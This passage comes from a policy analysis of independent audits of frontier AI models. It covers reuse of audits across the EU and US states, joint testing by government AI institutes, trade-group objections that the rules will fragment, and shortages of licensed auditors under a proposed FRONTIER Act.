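Other jurisdictions can readily use an audit's facts about a model, but not its judgements about the law. The developer must still justify to the EU's AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable, and no audit from elsewhere can replace that step. California's promise that an audit is relevant in court also has no effect in the EU.

The developer could reduce the 37 days by planning for Europe from the start. Testing in French and Polish during the first audit and having the IVO write one confidential report for all regulators would avoid most of the repetition. If the file reached Brussels late and the developer had updated the model in the meantime, the 40 days of biology tests might also need repeating.

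### Joint testing by governments

Government AI institutes have begun to find out whether their test results would match. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The international network of institutes had run three joint exercises by July 2025. In the first, members tested the same open model, Llama 3.1, and found that seemingly minor differences in method, and even in how they hosted the model, could change the reported results. The third tested AI agents, where there are many more such differences.

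This is useful preparation for mutual recognition, because a country can't sensibly accept another's result if its own institute would have reached a different one. It is still far from recognition, because a joint exercise doesn't oblige any member to accept another's findings, and the institutes test models, whereas an audit also covers a company's conduct. As a modest next step, the network could give two institutes the same finished audit, with all its evidence, and ask each to list the findings it would accept. If they agreed on 18 of 20, a trial agreement covering those kinds of findings would be reasonable.

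### The objection that rules will fragment

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objects that separate state and national schemes would fragment the rules for auditing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, makes a similar complaint about state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

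We can learn little about audits from either figure, because few of those laws concern frontier models and Illinois is the only state that requires audits of their developers. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as annual and independent. The FRONTIER Act's audit would be too, so a careful auditor could probably meet both requirements with one investigation and two reports.

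The objection will be stronger if more jurisdictions act. With the invented figures above, ten jurisdictions that each required a full audit would need 1,000 working days in total. If the first did a full audit and the other nine did only the missing parts, the total would be 433 days. A single worldwide standard would need little more than 100. Gap analysis would remove more than half of the burden without requiring jurisdictions to agree on the law, so a task force has good reason to design its report format for reuse.

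Some repeated audit work is worth paying for. If a second country's auditor retests the safeguards and gets past them, everyone benefits, including customers in the first country. Repeating interviews about facts that nobody disputes is wasteful.

A federal minimum would leave some fragmentation in place. It would also require someone to decide whether a state law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who that would be. Suppose a state requires an audit every three months by an auditor of the company's choice, while federal law requires one every six months by a licensed IVO. A court could reasonably find either law more protective, because the state's audits are more frequent but the federal ones are more independent. The bill could avoid years of litigation by letting states add requirements to the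 federal audit but not replace it.

### The worry about too few auditors

Licensing can also make auditors scarcer. Suppose eight companies reach the top tier of the FRONTIER Act and each needs 15 full-time specialists for its continuous assessment. Together they would need 120 people, or 40% of the field if there are 300 specialists in total. Some of those 300 would be ineligible because they recently worked for a developer, and others already have jobs testing models for governments.

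The bill allows for some of this. The duty to hire an IVO would start one year after the government first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. An IVO may subcontract work to specialists but remains responsible for it, so SecureBio could test for biological risks without needing the capacity to audit a whole company. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps new ones from entering the market.

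One gap is that the time limit starts for every developer as soon as one IVO has a free place, even if that IVO can take only one developer. Subcontracting could also hide a shortage. If four IVOs all used the same biology laboratory, developers would appear to have a choice of four auditors, but a mistake in the laboratory's method would affect all four reports.

A shortage of IVOs would probably harm developers less than they fear. The bill doesn't make a company wait for an IVO's approval before it releases a model, so a shortage would mainly produce late or thin reports. Those reports would hurt the public, and officials could also tolerate a poor auditor because they have no replacement. The danger is smaller in California for now, because nobody has to hire an IVO and registration requires no exam.

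A task force could ease the shortage by recommending separate licences for separate skills, such as biology, cybersecurity and investigating a company's conduct. The 2020 proposal described narrow licences as more realistic than a general one. A five-person cybersecurity firm could then qualify within months. New auditors could start with a provisional licence, under which an experienced auditor rechecks their first two or three audits. This would take up some of the experts' time at first, but it would train more experts and show the licensing body how each newcomer works before any regulator has to rely on that newcomer's work alone.
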